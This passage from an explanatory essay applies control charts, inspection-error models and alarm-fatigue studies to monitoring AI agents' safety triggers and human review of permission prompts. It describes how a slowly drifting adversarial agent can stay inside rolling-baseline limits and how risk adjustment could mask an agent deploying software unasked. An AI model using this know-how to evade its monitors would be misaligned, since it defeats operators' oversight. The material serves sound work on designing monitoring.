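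Plotting daily instead of weekly counts speeds up detection only slightly. The doubling then adds about 12 triggers to a daily average of 583, a shift of half a standard deviation. According to the run lengths in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the Shewhart chart needs about 155 days to detect this shift, or 22 weeks, the same as with weekly counts. The CUSUM needs 38 days, a week or two less than before, but false signals now come about once every 465 days instead of once every 465 weeks.

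### When the limits are wrong

These delays are optimistic, because the formula for the limits assumes that every action has the same independent chance of triggering the monitor. Real triggers tend to cluster, since blocked agents try again and a few users may account for most of the blocks. In hospitals, a single patient can produce over a quarter of the recorded alarms. Suppose triggers always come in runs of four from the same session. The weekly average stays at 4,083, but the standard deviation doubles to about 128. The old limits are then only 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, and false signals come every seven or eight weeks. If the operator widens the limits to match, the Shewhart chart takes around 100 weeks to detect a doubling of harm, and the CUSUM takes about 22.

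Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion, and it is easiest to see in very large samples. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an example from emergency departments in the UK's National Health Service, which saw about 95% of patients within four hours over 20 weeks. With about 280,000 patients a week, the p-chart's limits are only about 0.12 percentage points from the centre line, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. A chart with limits based on the differences between successive weeks shows only common-cause variation.

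David Laney's p′ chart ("p-prime") corrects the limits by measuring the variation instead of assuming it. The operator converts each week's rate into standard deviations from the centre line, averages the absolute differences between successive weeks and divides by 1.128. The result, σ_z, is about 1 if the p-chart's assumption holds. Multiplying the width of the limits by σ_z gives the p′ chart. For the emergency departments, σ_z is about 10.7. Laney writes in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* that this factor captures variation between samples that the binomial assumption doesn't explain. With a million actions a week, the running example's p-chart is at least as exposed to this problem. If the false positive rate varied by a twentieth of its value from week to week, that would add a standard deviation of 200 triggers, three times the variation the p-chart formula allows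 for.

Laney's correction sets the limits too narrow when neighbouring weeks resemble each other, for instance because a large software project runs for months. Differences between successive weeks then understate the total variation. If the correlation from one week to the next is 0.5, the nominal three-sigma limits are really at about 2.1 sigma, and a point falls outside them about once in 29 weeks with no special cause.

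The chart also depends on its baseline. Even a sound 25-week baseline leaves an uncertainty of about 13 triggers in the centre line, enough to change the 22-week delay to anything from 15 to 34 weeks. A baseline from a period when the monitor was already faulty is worse, because it builds the fault into the centre line. If the monitor had never caught anything, the centre line would be 4,000 and the chart would show no problem. NIST notes that "in control" means only that a process is predictable, and its level may still be unacceptable.

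Very rare events need a different kind of chart. Suppose the operator separately counts attempts to delete a production database, which average 0.8 a week. The three-sigma upper limit is 3.48, so four attempts in a week give a signal, and NIST puts the chance of that at 0.9% instead of the intended 0.1%. The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart could never show an improvement. Plotting the time between events avoids waiting for a full week's count. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) did this with escalator faults and repair times. Its CUSUM chart would have signaled by the 16th observation even at a setting that gives a false signal about once every 3,000 observations. A Shewhart chart missed the change even at a setting that gives one every 50.

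### Baselines for agents that keep changing

Agents and their work change for legitimate reasons, so an operator may prefer to keep updating the baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and rolling baselines in a simulation of five agents that answered questions from their own databases and learned from one another. The correct answers to some questions changed over time. The chart tracked one number summarising how the group's answers had shifted. With a fixed baseline, it signalled repeatedly as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. These false signals largely disappeared with a rolling baseline of the previous 200 rounds.

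Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving out a planted phrase in place of its real answers. The rolling chart signalled clearly when the agent reached its full rate of 75% within 10 rounds. When the agent took 800 rounds to reach that rate, the chart's limits drifted along with it and the trajectory stayed largely inside them, while the other agents' accuracy suffered lasting damage. Helm and colleagues prove that a rolling baseline can detect a lasting shift only until the shift fills the window, and that a sufficiently slow change can escape detection. A CUSUM with a rolling reference level has the same limitation. They conjecture that no monitoring procedure can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow adversary.

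They charted agents' answers, but the argument applies to any statistic, including a trigger rate, whose baseline is re-estimated from recent data. In the running example, a Shewhart chart with a rolling 25-week baseline would have about a one-in-three chance of signalling a doubling of harmful actions before the baseline absorbed the new level. Hospitals also have to choose how to set a baseline. The radiology department described in *State of the AI* monitors its algorithms weekly and takes the limits for its count charts from earlier counts.

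*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) instead adapts the decision limit to try to hold a CUSUM's false signals at a rate the designer chooses. That guarantee covers periods without drift. If the limit keeps adapting after a real change, it may adjust to the extra signals and hide the change, much as a fixed quota of triggers hides a rise in harm.

### When the inspector makes mistakes

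Even a chart with perfect limits would not answer the main question of why the data changed. In NIST's terms, a signal means that the current data no longer seem to come from the same population as the baseline. In a factory, people look first for a problem in the production process, because the usual theory assumes that inspectors make no mistakes.

Case dropped that assumption in *The p Control Chart under Inspection Error* (1980). *The Application of Multinomial Control Charts for Inspection Error* (Chen, Chang and Chen, 2011) summarises the model, in which the charted share of defects includes both bad items that inspectors catch and good items that they wrongly reject. This is the mixture equation with an inspector in place of the monitor. A p-chart of inspected items therefore always reflects both the quality of the product and the accuracy of the inspector.

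Case compared three ways of setting the limits. The best-performing method calculates ordinary limits for the true share of defects and then converts them with the mixture equation. It would work badly in the running example. Ordinary limits around 100 harmful actions are 70 and 130, which convert to about 4,058 and 4,107 triggers. False alarms make the weekly count vary much more than that, so about 70% of ordinary weeks would fall outside the limits. When harm is rare, the limits have to be calculated from the error-prone rate itself, as they were above.

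Chen and colleagues extended the analysis to products with several grades and found that ignoring inspectors' errors can greatly increase false signals. In their example, 80% of items have good translucence, 10% are perfect and 10% are not translucent, and inspectors put a tenth of each grade into a neighbouring one. A chart designed to give false signals in 5% of samples gave them in 65%, although the product had not changed. Adjusting the expected share of each grade for the known inspection errors reduced this to 4.4%.

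The adjustment requires knowing the error rates. Chen and Yang (2022), in *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction*, apply what amounts to the Rogan–Gladen correction to each point before plotting it. They acknowledge that the error rates are usually unknown and suggest trying several plausible values to see how the chart changes.

Such a chart would be easy to misread for a safety monitor. Its vertical axis would show harmful actions, with a centre line at 100 and a standard deviation of about 77. A doubling of harmful actions would still be a shift of 1.3 standard deviations, because the correction scales the signal and the noise by the same factor. A slight rise in the monitor's false positive rate would look the same, because the correction treats the monitor's error rates as fixed, so any change in them appears as a change in the agents' behaviour.

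### Narrowing down the cause

The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners consider finding the root cause of a detected problem a prominent challenge. Control-chart theory offers some help, starting with an estimate of when the change occurred. When a CUSUM signals, the operator can count back to the last week in which the total was zero and compare that date with the release history of the agent and the monitor. But the estimate can be well off. In a worked example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean rises at the eighth observation and the chart signals at the twelfth, but the total has been above zero since the second. Counting back would date the change six observations too early, which on a weekly chart could easily lead the operator to the wrong release.

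Rational subgrouping gives more information. JMP describes it as grouping data collected close together in time or under similar conditions, so that variation within a group reflects only common causes. For AI agents, this suggests separate charts for each agent version, monitor version and type of task. Suppose an operator randomly assigns half the work to a new agent and half to the old one, and the same monitor checks both. If both trigger rates jump in the week of a classifier update, the update is the likely cause. If only the new agent's rate rises, a general change in the monitor or the workload can't explain it, although the new agent may trigger the monitor more often without being more harmful.

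Splitting the data also makes each chart slower. With 500,000 actions a week on each chart, a doubling of one agent's harmful actions is a shift of only 0.9 standard deviations. The average delay rises from 22 weeks to about 51 on a Shewhart chart, and from 7 to about 12 on a CUSUM. False signals also become more frequent, and 20 separate Shewhart charts would produce one about every 18 weeks. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, examined this problem in five common methods for detecting drift in machine-learning data, and noted that small false positive rates add up to frequent alerts when systems run many checks repeatedly. The population stability index, a widely used measure, gave many false alarms on small batches but improved substantially once batches exceeded about 200 samples.

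A chart can also adjust for the difficulty of the work. A surgeon who takes sicker patients will lose more of them, so in 2000 Steiner and colleagues introduced a risk-adjusted CUSUM that weighs each outcome against the patient's predicted risk of death, r. In a version designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds log(2/(1 + r)) to the running total and a survival subtracts log(1 + r). *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes later refinements that keep the rate of false signals constant as the mix of risks varies.

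The same formula works for triggers. In the earlier example, where deployment work makes up a growing share of actions, triggers rise from 2,900 to 4,800 per million actions, far above a p-chart's upper limit of about 3,061. On a risk-adjusted chart, each deployment action that passes without a trigger subtracts about 0.02 from the total, because it had a 2% chance of a false alarm. A routine edit that passes without a trigger subtracts only 0.001. The chart therefore allows for the extra triggers that come with more deployment work.

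However, risk adjustment can hide a fault in the agent. Adjusting for an increase in deployments is right if users asked for them, but if the agent has begun to deploy software without being asked, the adjustment discounts the behaviour the operator wants to catch. Predicting risk from what the user requested is safer than predicting it from what the agent chose to do.

Operators can also chart the actions that reach the monitor separately from its verdicts. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to track changes in a medical model's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts, and in the relationship between them. If triggers jump while the kinds of command reaching a safety monitor look the same, it becomes more likely that the monitor has changed. The commands may still have changed in a way the input chart doesn't record.

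Factories can check inspectors more directly through measurement-system analysis. Engineers give inspectors parts whose condition is already known, often more than once, and record how often the verdicts are correct and whether repeated verdicts on the same part agree. Because the parts don't change, a change in the verdicts must come from the inspection. The equivalents for a safety monitor are seeded tests and replays of old logs through the monitor's current version.

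## Experiments on how people respond to frequent and rare alarms

The error rates of a person who answers a monitor's triggers, or does the monitoring, can change with how often alarms come, how many are true and how long the person has been working. Control charts usually treat an inspector's error rates as fixed. Psychologists can measure the changes in a laboratory because they set the base rate and know which alarms are true.

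### Alarms that are often wrong

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues gave participants a tracking task while a detector issued warnings of varying precision. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses to the warnings. People responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At moderate to low precision, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, as if people were choosing between dropping the tracking task and finishing it first. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs.

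A slow response can be optimal because checking an alarm uses resources. If a check uses resources worth c, ignoring a true alarm loses L, and the alarm's precision is p, then checking is worthwhile when pL is greater than c. In the running example p is about 2%, so checking a trigger is worthwhile only if L is more than about 49 times c. A person who ignores most triggers may therefore be responding rationally to the alarm's low precision.

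People sometimes respond to alarms inefficiently. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 undergraduates perform a demanding task while cockpit-style alarms interrupted them. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or to none.

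Responding to alarms at the same rate that they are true can lower accuracy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who always responds is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Matching can also cause a person to stop fewer harmful actions when a monitor is made stricter, even though the monitor flags more of them. Suppose monitor A from the earlier example, watching agents that propose 100 harmful actions in a million, only alerts a person instead of blocking. At a threshold of 3.00, it flags 73 harmful actions among 1,422 triggers, a precision of 5.1%. A person who responded to 5.1% of triggers, and couldn't tell the harmful ones from false alarms, would act on about 3.7 of the 73. Lowering the threshold to 2.00 makes the monitor flag 95 harmful actions,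 but precision falls to 0.4%, so the person would act on about 0.4 of them.

This calculation extrapolates well beyond the precisions that Bliss and colleagues tested, and an agent's user can usually read the proposed command, which should help them pick out the true triggers. The calculation still shows why an operator needs to know what people do after a trigger, since the trigger rate counts only the monitor's decisions.

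### Compliance and reliance

Trust in an alarm consists of compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. The distinction came out of an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), in which people judged a stimulus with the help of a warning that was sometimes useless. Participants partly adjusted to the warning's validity with experience, but they kept responding to invalid warnings throughout. They found these especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information they were judging.

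False alarms mainly make people less likely to respond when an alarm sounds (compliance), while missed dangers mainly make them less likely to trust its silence (reliance). In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that pilots complied less with a traffic alert as its false alarms increased. Wickens and Colcombe still considered a high false alarm rate justified, because alerts prone to misses appeared to be harmful. A ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved the pilots' accuracy and their performance on another task.

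An AI agent user's reliance on the monitor matters most when triggers are rare. When the monitor in the running example stays silent, it is right 99.998% of the time, which gives the user a good reason to stop watching the agent. If the user does stop, the 17 harmful actions that the monitor misses each week get no second check. If the monitor became laxer, the user would see fewer interruptions and might trust it more.

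### Rare targets

When people do the searching themselves, they miss more dangerous items if those items are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of trials containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

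How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare targets were different objects from the common ones, so some may have been harder to recognise. If the same pattern holds for people reviewing an agent's actions, reviewers could have a good overall catch rate and still miss most instances of the rarest kinds of harm.

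One explanation is that the reviewer's threshold shifts. In a later baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the share of bags with guns or knives fell from 50% to 2%. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports that people mainly became less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon.

Inattention may also explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search. The 60 participants whose data were analysed were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the group with rare targets missed more of them. Once a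 statistical model included mind wandering, adding target frequency generally did little to improve its predictions. But the differences between models were often small, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people where they had not yet looked. Planted targets worked better. In a search where 10% of displays held a target, the study's 102 students found more of the real targets when the experimenters added 50 displays with known answers and gave feedback on them. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind.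 Testing a human reviewer with planted cases can therefore raise the catch rate that the test is supposed to measure, mainly for harm that resembles the planted cases.

### Standards that widen when harm becomes rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reported an apparently opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share later fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students whose mix stayed the same did not change their answers.

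That experiment had only 21 usable participants, but the effect recurred in six more studies with different samples. It persisted when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked students to be consistent, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent. When they made blue dots more common instead, students became less likely to call a dot blue.

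The version closest to safety review had 84 students act as members of a research ethics board. Each student approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which other people had already rated from ethical to unethical. For half the students, unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and those students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. (In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it really caused itching.)

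Feedback may explain why rarity makes people laxer in some experiments and stricter in others. Lyu and colleagues had people judge coloured dots as the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%, sometimes telling them after each answer whether it was right. Once blue became rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue with this feedback and more dots blue without it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback draws attention to false alarms, which make up more of the errors when targets are rare. People without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often, and may correct for a shift in their judgement that hasn't happened.

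A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave a similar result, except that people who had just received feedback did not widen their standard. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners who became more reluctant to declare rare matches when they had feedback, but did not shift in either direction without it. Widening standards may therefore be less of a problem among trained reviewers.

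Where the effect does occur, it undermines the common assumption that a steady flag rate means the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 actions a week, of which 100 are clearly harmful and 200 are borderline. The reviewer rejects all the clearly harmful actions and a fifth of the borderline ones, 140 in total. The agent then improves, so that only 60 actions are clearly harmful, while the number of borderline ones stays at 200. If the reviewer now rejects two fifths of the borderline actions, the total is still 140, and the flag rate stays at 14% even though clearly harmful actions have fallen by 40%. The rate could also stay steady while the agent got worse, if the reviewer rejected fewer borderline actions.

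A reviewer who gets feedback may distort the rate in the other direction. Suppose the reviewer in the same example starts to miss a fifth of the clearly harmful actions and rejects only a tenth of the borderline ones. Rejections then fall from 140 to 68, a 51% drop that overstates the agent's improvement.

A fixed classifier doesn't shift its threshold in response to recent cases. But people often label the examples used to train or test it, and their standards can shift this way. An operator could check for this by mixing some previously labeled cases into each new batch and comparing their old and new labels.

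### Repeated warnings

A warning can also lose its effect through repetition, even if it is always correct. Anderson, Vance and colleagues studied this habituation to computer security warnings in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), scanning people's brains while showing them the same warnings several times. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and fell further with later ones. It fell less when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

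*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by some of the same researchers, adds evidence about behaviour, which is useful because a weaker brain response does not prove that people will ignore a warning. Brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week showed that attention declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings changed in appearance.

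### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Permission prompts in a coding agent are another kind of repeated warning. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment comparing people who answered these prompts with the classifier in auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

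The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two cells of the table below follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
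| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that people would have added little as a second check. They blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Letting either one block a command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

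With more than a thousand testers, sampling error is small, and a 95% interval for the human catch rate is about 12% to 16%. It is much less certain that this rate would hold elsewhere. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on projects that were not their own, so a destructive command would not have hurt them. A developer protecting a production database would probably take more care. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

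Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic does not report how often people or the classifier blocked the harmless commands in the same sessions. Without those false positive rates, we can't tell how well either distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones. People would have had to catch more than six times as many harmful commands to match the classifier, so the classifier would likely have caught more even if the setting distorted the results considerably.

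Testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. An operator who tracked how often people rejected an agent's requests could see a similar fall during long sessions, even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall comparison. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic says the swap came partway through the session, but not whether its position was random. If it was not, early and late commands may have differed in other ways.

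Even placing the dangerous command at a random position within each session would not remove the problem entirely. A command can follow 50 prompts only in a session with more than 50, and testers who click through quickly may reach that number more often. In a stronger design, researchers would randomly assign each tester, before the session began, to see the command in place of either the tenth prompt or the sixtieth, and would keep every tester working until the sixtieth.

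### Habituation, rational discounting or tiredness

If the decline is real, it could have at least three causes. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester had seen the same dialogue box many times, had learned that the requests were nearly always harmless, and had been working for a while. Anthropic's design cannot separate the effects of these three factors because they increase together. To separate them, a study would have to change one while holding the others constant.

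| Explanation | What to change | What to hold constant | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The warning's appearance | Precision, number of warnings, time worked | Attention recovers when the warning looks new |
| Rational discounting | Precision, or the cost of ignoring a true alarm | Appearance, number of warnings, time worked | Responses follow the precision and the stakes |
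| Tiredness | Rest, or time worked before the test | Appearance, precision, number of warnings | Responses recover after rest and decline with work alone |

The security-warning experiments come closest to isolating habituation, because a new design does not make a warning more accurate or give the user a rest. The partial recovery between days is weaker evidence of habituation, since a night's sleep would also relieve tiredness. Getty and colleagues tested rational discounting by varying the alarm's precision under explicit payoffs. Mind wandering, which Dewis and colleagues measured by asking people directly, could accompany habituation, tiredness or rational discounting.

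A steep fall in the testers' attention could be a rational response to a run of harmless prompts. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are and, after n harmless ones, estimates the chance that the next one is dangerous as 1/(n + 2), a standard rule for learning from a run of identical outcomes. The estimate is 14% after 5 harmless prompts and about 2% after 50. A tester who expects almost no danger has less reason to read the prompts. These figures are not predictions of the share of planted commands that testers would block, because the commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them.

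Harmful prompts were rare and nobody told the testers whether their answers were right, so a widening of standards like the one in Levari's experiments would have shifted the result in the opposite direction. But Levari's participants had to look at every item, and their judgements changed mainly on ambiguous ones. A person with a strict idea of what counts as dangerous can still approve a dangerous command without reading it.

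Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Changing the appearance of a prompt should help with habituation, but it would not help a user who has correctly learned that the prompts are almost always harmless. That user needs a more precise monitor. If the problem is fatigue, the remedy is a break or fewer prompts. The same explanations could account for the high approval rates that Anthropic reports from ordinary use.

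### Air traffic controllers

Laboratory findings about false alarms do not always hold for experienced people at work. In air traffic control, a conflict alert warns that two aircraft may soon come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities. They classified each alert as true or false and checked whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft ended up too close together.

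Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found no pattern of slower or fewer responses to true alerts at facilities with more false ones. Such a pattern would have suggested that false alarms had taught controllers to ignore the system. They also found no increase in aircraft coming too close. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from real work with real consequences, but it has limits. It compares false alarm rates across only five facilities, which may also have differed in traffic or staffing. The alerts were also far more precise than those of the monitor in the running example, at 53% compared with 2%. At that precision, a controller weighing the pros and cons of responding would have good reason to respond to most alerts, so the result is compatible with rational discounting. It is harder to reconcile with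 probability matching, under which people with no other information would ignore nearly half of the true alerts.

Controllers also watch the aircraft themselves, so a lack of response to an alert is a poor measure of inattention. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most of the alerts it examined drew no response from controllers and many were very brief. In some cases the controller may already have dealt with the conflict. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the length of alerts and the timing of responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route facilities were nuisances. This figure is not directly comparable with the 47%, because a correct alert can still be a nuisance if the controller has already acted.

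False alarms can also have harmful effects that response times don't measure. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) describes a system in which experts judged 313 conflict alerts, more than 99% of those reviewed, to be false. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said that false alerts increased their workload and 38% said that the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. These are the controllers' own impressions, and they do not show whether anyone responded more slowly to a true alert.

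The most important difference between controllers and users of an AI agent seems to be how closely they watch. A controller follows the traffic continuously and can often spot a conflict without the alert. A developer who leaves an agent to work for an hour may know nothing about a dangerous command until the prompt appears, and so depends much more on reading it.

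## Recordings of hospital alarms and sepsis alerts

Some hospitals store the heart traces and pressure readings behind every bedside alarm, so experts can later review the recordings and decide whether each alarm was right. These reviews measure the monitor's precision in real use and often show why it made mistakes.

### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

Drew and colleagues stored all the data from bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Of these, 1,154,201 concerned heart rhythm, 612,927 concerned vital signs outside their set limits, and 791,632 were technical, such as a loose electrode. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or 160 if all 77 beds are counted.

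Four nurse scientists then annotated 12,671 alarms for the six rhythm types considered important enough to sound aloud. They compared each alarm with seven ECG leads (separate electrical views of the heart) and, when available, blood pressure and oxygen readings. When two of the nurses rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%. The nurses judged 88.8% of all the annotated alarms false, so the monitors' precision was about 11%. Because they annotated only alarms, the study could not measure the monitors' catch rate.

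| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 96.7% |

Some of the excess came from how the monitors were set. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the high rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, about 211 an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and switched the rhythm alarm to a text-only alert. Nurses had also turned on pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, and without it the monitor could misclassify paced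 beats as a dangerous rhythm.

Another patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 annotated alarms, or 45%. This patient's heartbeats produced only a small electrical spike in the six limb leads, so the monitor undercounted them and reported pauses and asystole (a stopped heart), even though the seventh lead showed the beats clearly. The patient's condition set off the alarms, but an algorithm that used every lead could have avoided them. The same fault was widespread, with at least one lead showing a visible heartbeat in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms. This patient was not the only reason for the low precision, because even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

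Annotation also showed that only 9% of the false alarms came with a poor signal. Better skin preparation would therefore not have prevented most of them, although many hospitals had acted on the belief that poor electrode contact was to blame.

The two patients look alike in a simple count, since each is one bed with thousands of alarms. But reducing the first patient's alarms required a nurse to change a setting, while reducing the second's required the manufacturer to change the algorithm. Counts are also hard to compare between hospitals. An earlier database from other intensive care units had 48 alarms per bed per day, about a quarter of UCSF's figure. Drew and colleagues think this is probably because it covered only patients with a pressure line in an artery, who are usually sedated and move less. That would be a difference in case mix, although the two hospitals also used different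 makes of monitor.

### Correct alarms that call for no action

The most common alarm at UCSF was for premature ventricular contractions, which are extra heartbeats, with 854,901 alarms in the month. When hospitals began monitoring hearts in the late 1960s, doctors believed these beats led to lethal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. In 1989 a large trial found more deaths among patients given such drugs than among those given a placebo, and doctors stopped treating the beats. The alarm became unnecessary because medical knowledge changed, while the monitor and the patients stayed the same.

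In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured the correctness and usefulness of alarms separately. They filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital, in 20 sessions in intensive care and 20 on a general ward, with up to six cameras per room. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's physical state. They called a valid alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have but staff missed or misread it. In intensive care, 75.6% of the alarms about patients' condition were valid and 12.9% were actionable. On the ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%.

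| Alarm | Intensive care: valid | Intensive care: actionable | Ward: valid | Ward: actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 82.7% | 38.6% | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| Heart rate | 95.4% | 1.0% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Respiratory rate | 80.8% | 13.5% | 48.1% | 1.0% |
| All types | 75.6% | 12.9% | 38.9% | 1.0% |

The ward's heart-rate alarms show the gap between accuracy and usefulness most clearly. When checked against the heart traces, 87% of the 266 alarms were accurate, but none gave a nurse anything to do. A more accurate sensor would barely help, but changing the alarm limits might. A monitor of AI agents could have the same problem if, for example, it correctly flagged every write to a shared folder and users always approved the writes.

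The percentages do not describe the whole hospital, because Bonafide and colleagues deliberately approached nurses whose patients had high alarm rates. Whether an alarm counted as actionable also depended partly on what staff did. Reviewers could add alarms that staff should have acted on, but they had to judge this from a recording.

### Slower responses after many needless alarms

Bonafide and colleagues then measured how long nurses took to reach a child, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They counted only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, and grouped them by the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. The response times below come from a statistical model.

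| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The unmodelled ward figures are less regular. The median response took 9.8 minutes in the lowest group and 8.3 in the highest, so the typical response was no slower after 80 needless alarms. But the slowest quarter of responses took more than 17.8 minutes in the lowest group and more than 57.6 in the highest. The highest group contained only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care, and it did not differ significantly from the middle group in either unit.

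A high alarm count does not always mean that anyone is ignoring alarms. In five hours, one child in intensive care set off 1,430 of the study's 5,070 alarms, but a nurse was at the bedside for 1,378 of them. Bonafide and colleagues left this child out of the analysis, which did not change the result.

They describe the link between needless alarms and slow responses as consistent with alarm fatigue and name several other possible causes. The sample was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the child's age and severity of illness, any of which might affect both the alarms and the response. All the filming took place in the daytime on weekdays. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them. The earlier alarms also came from the same child, so a nurse who had repeatedly checked that child and found nothing wrong had good reason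 to expect nothing the next time, which is rational discounting rather than habituation.

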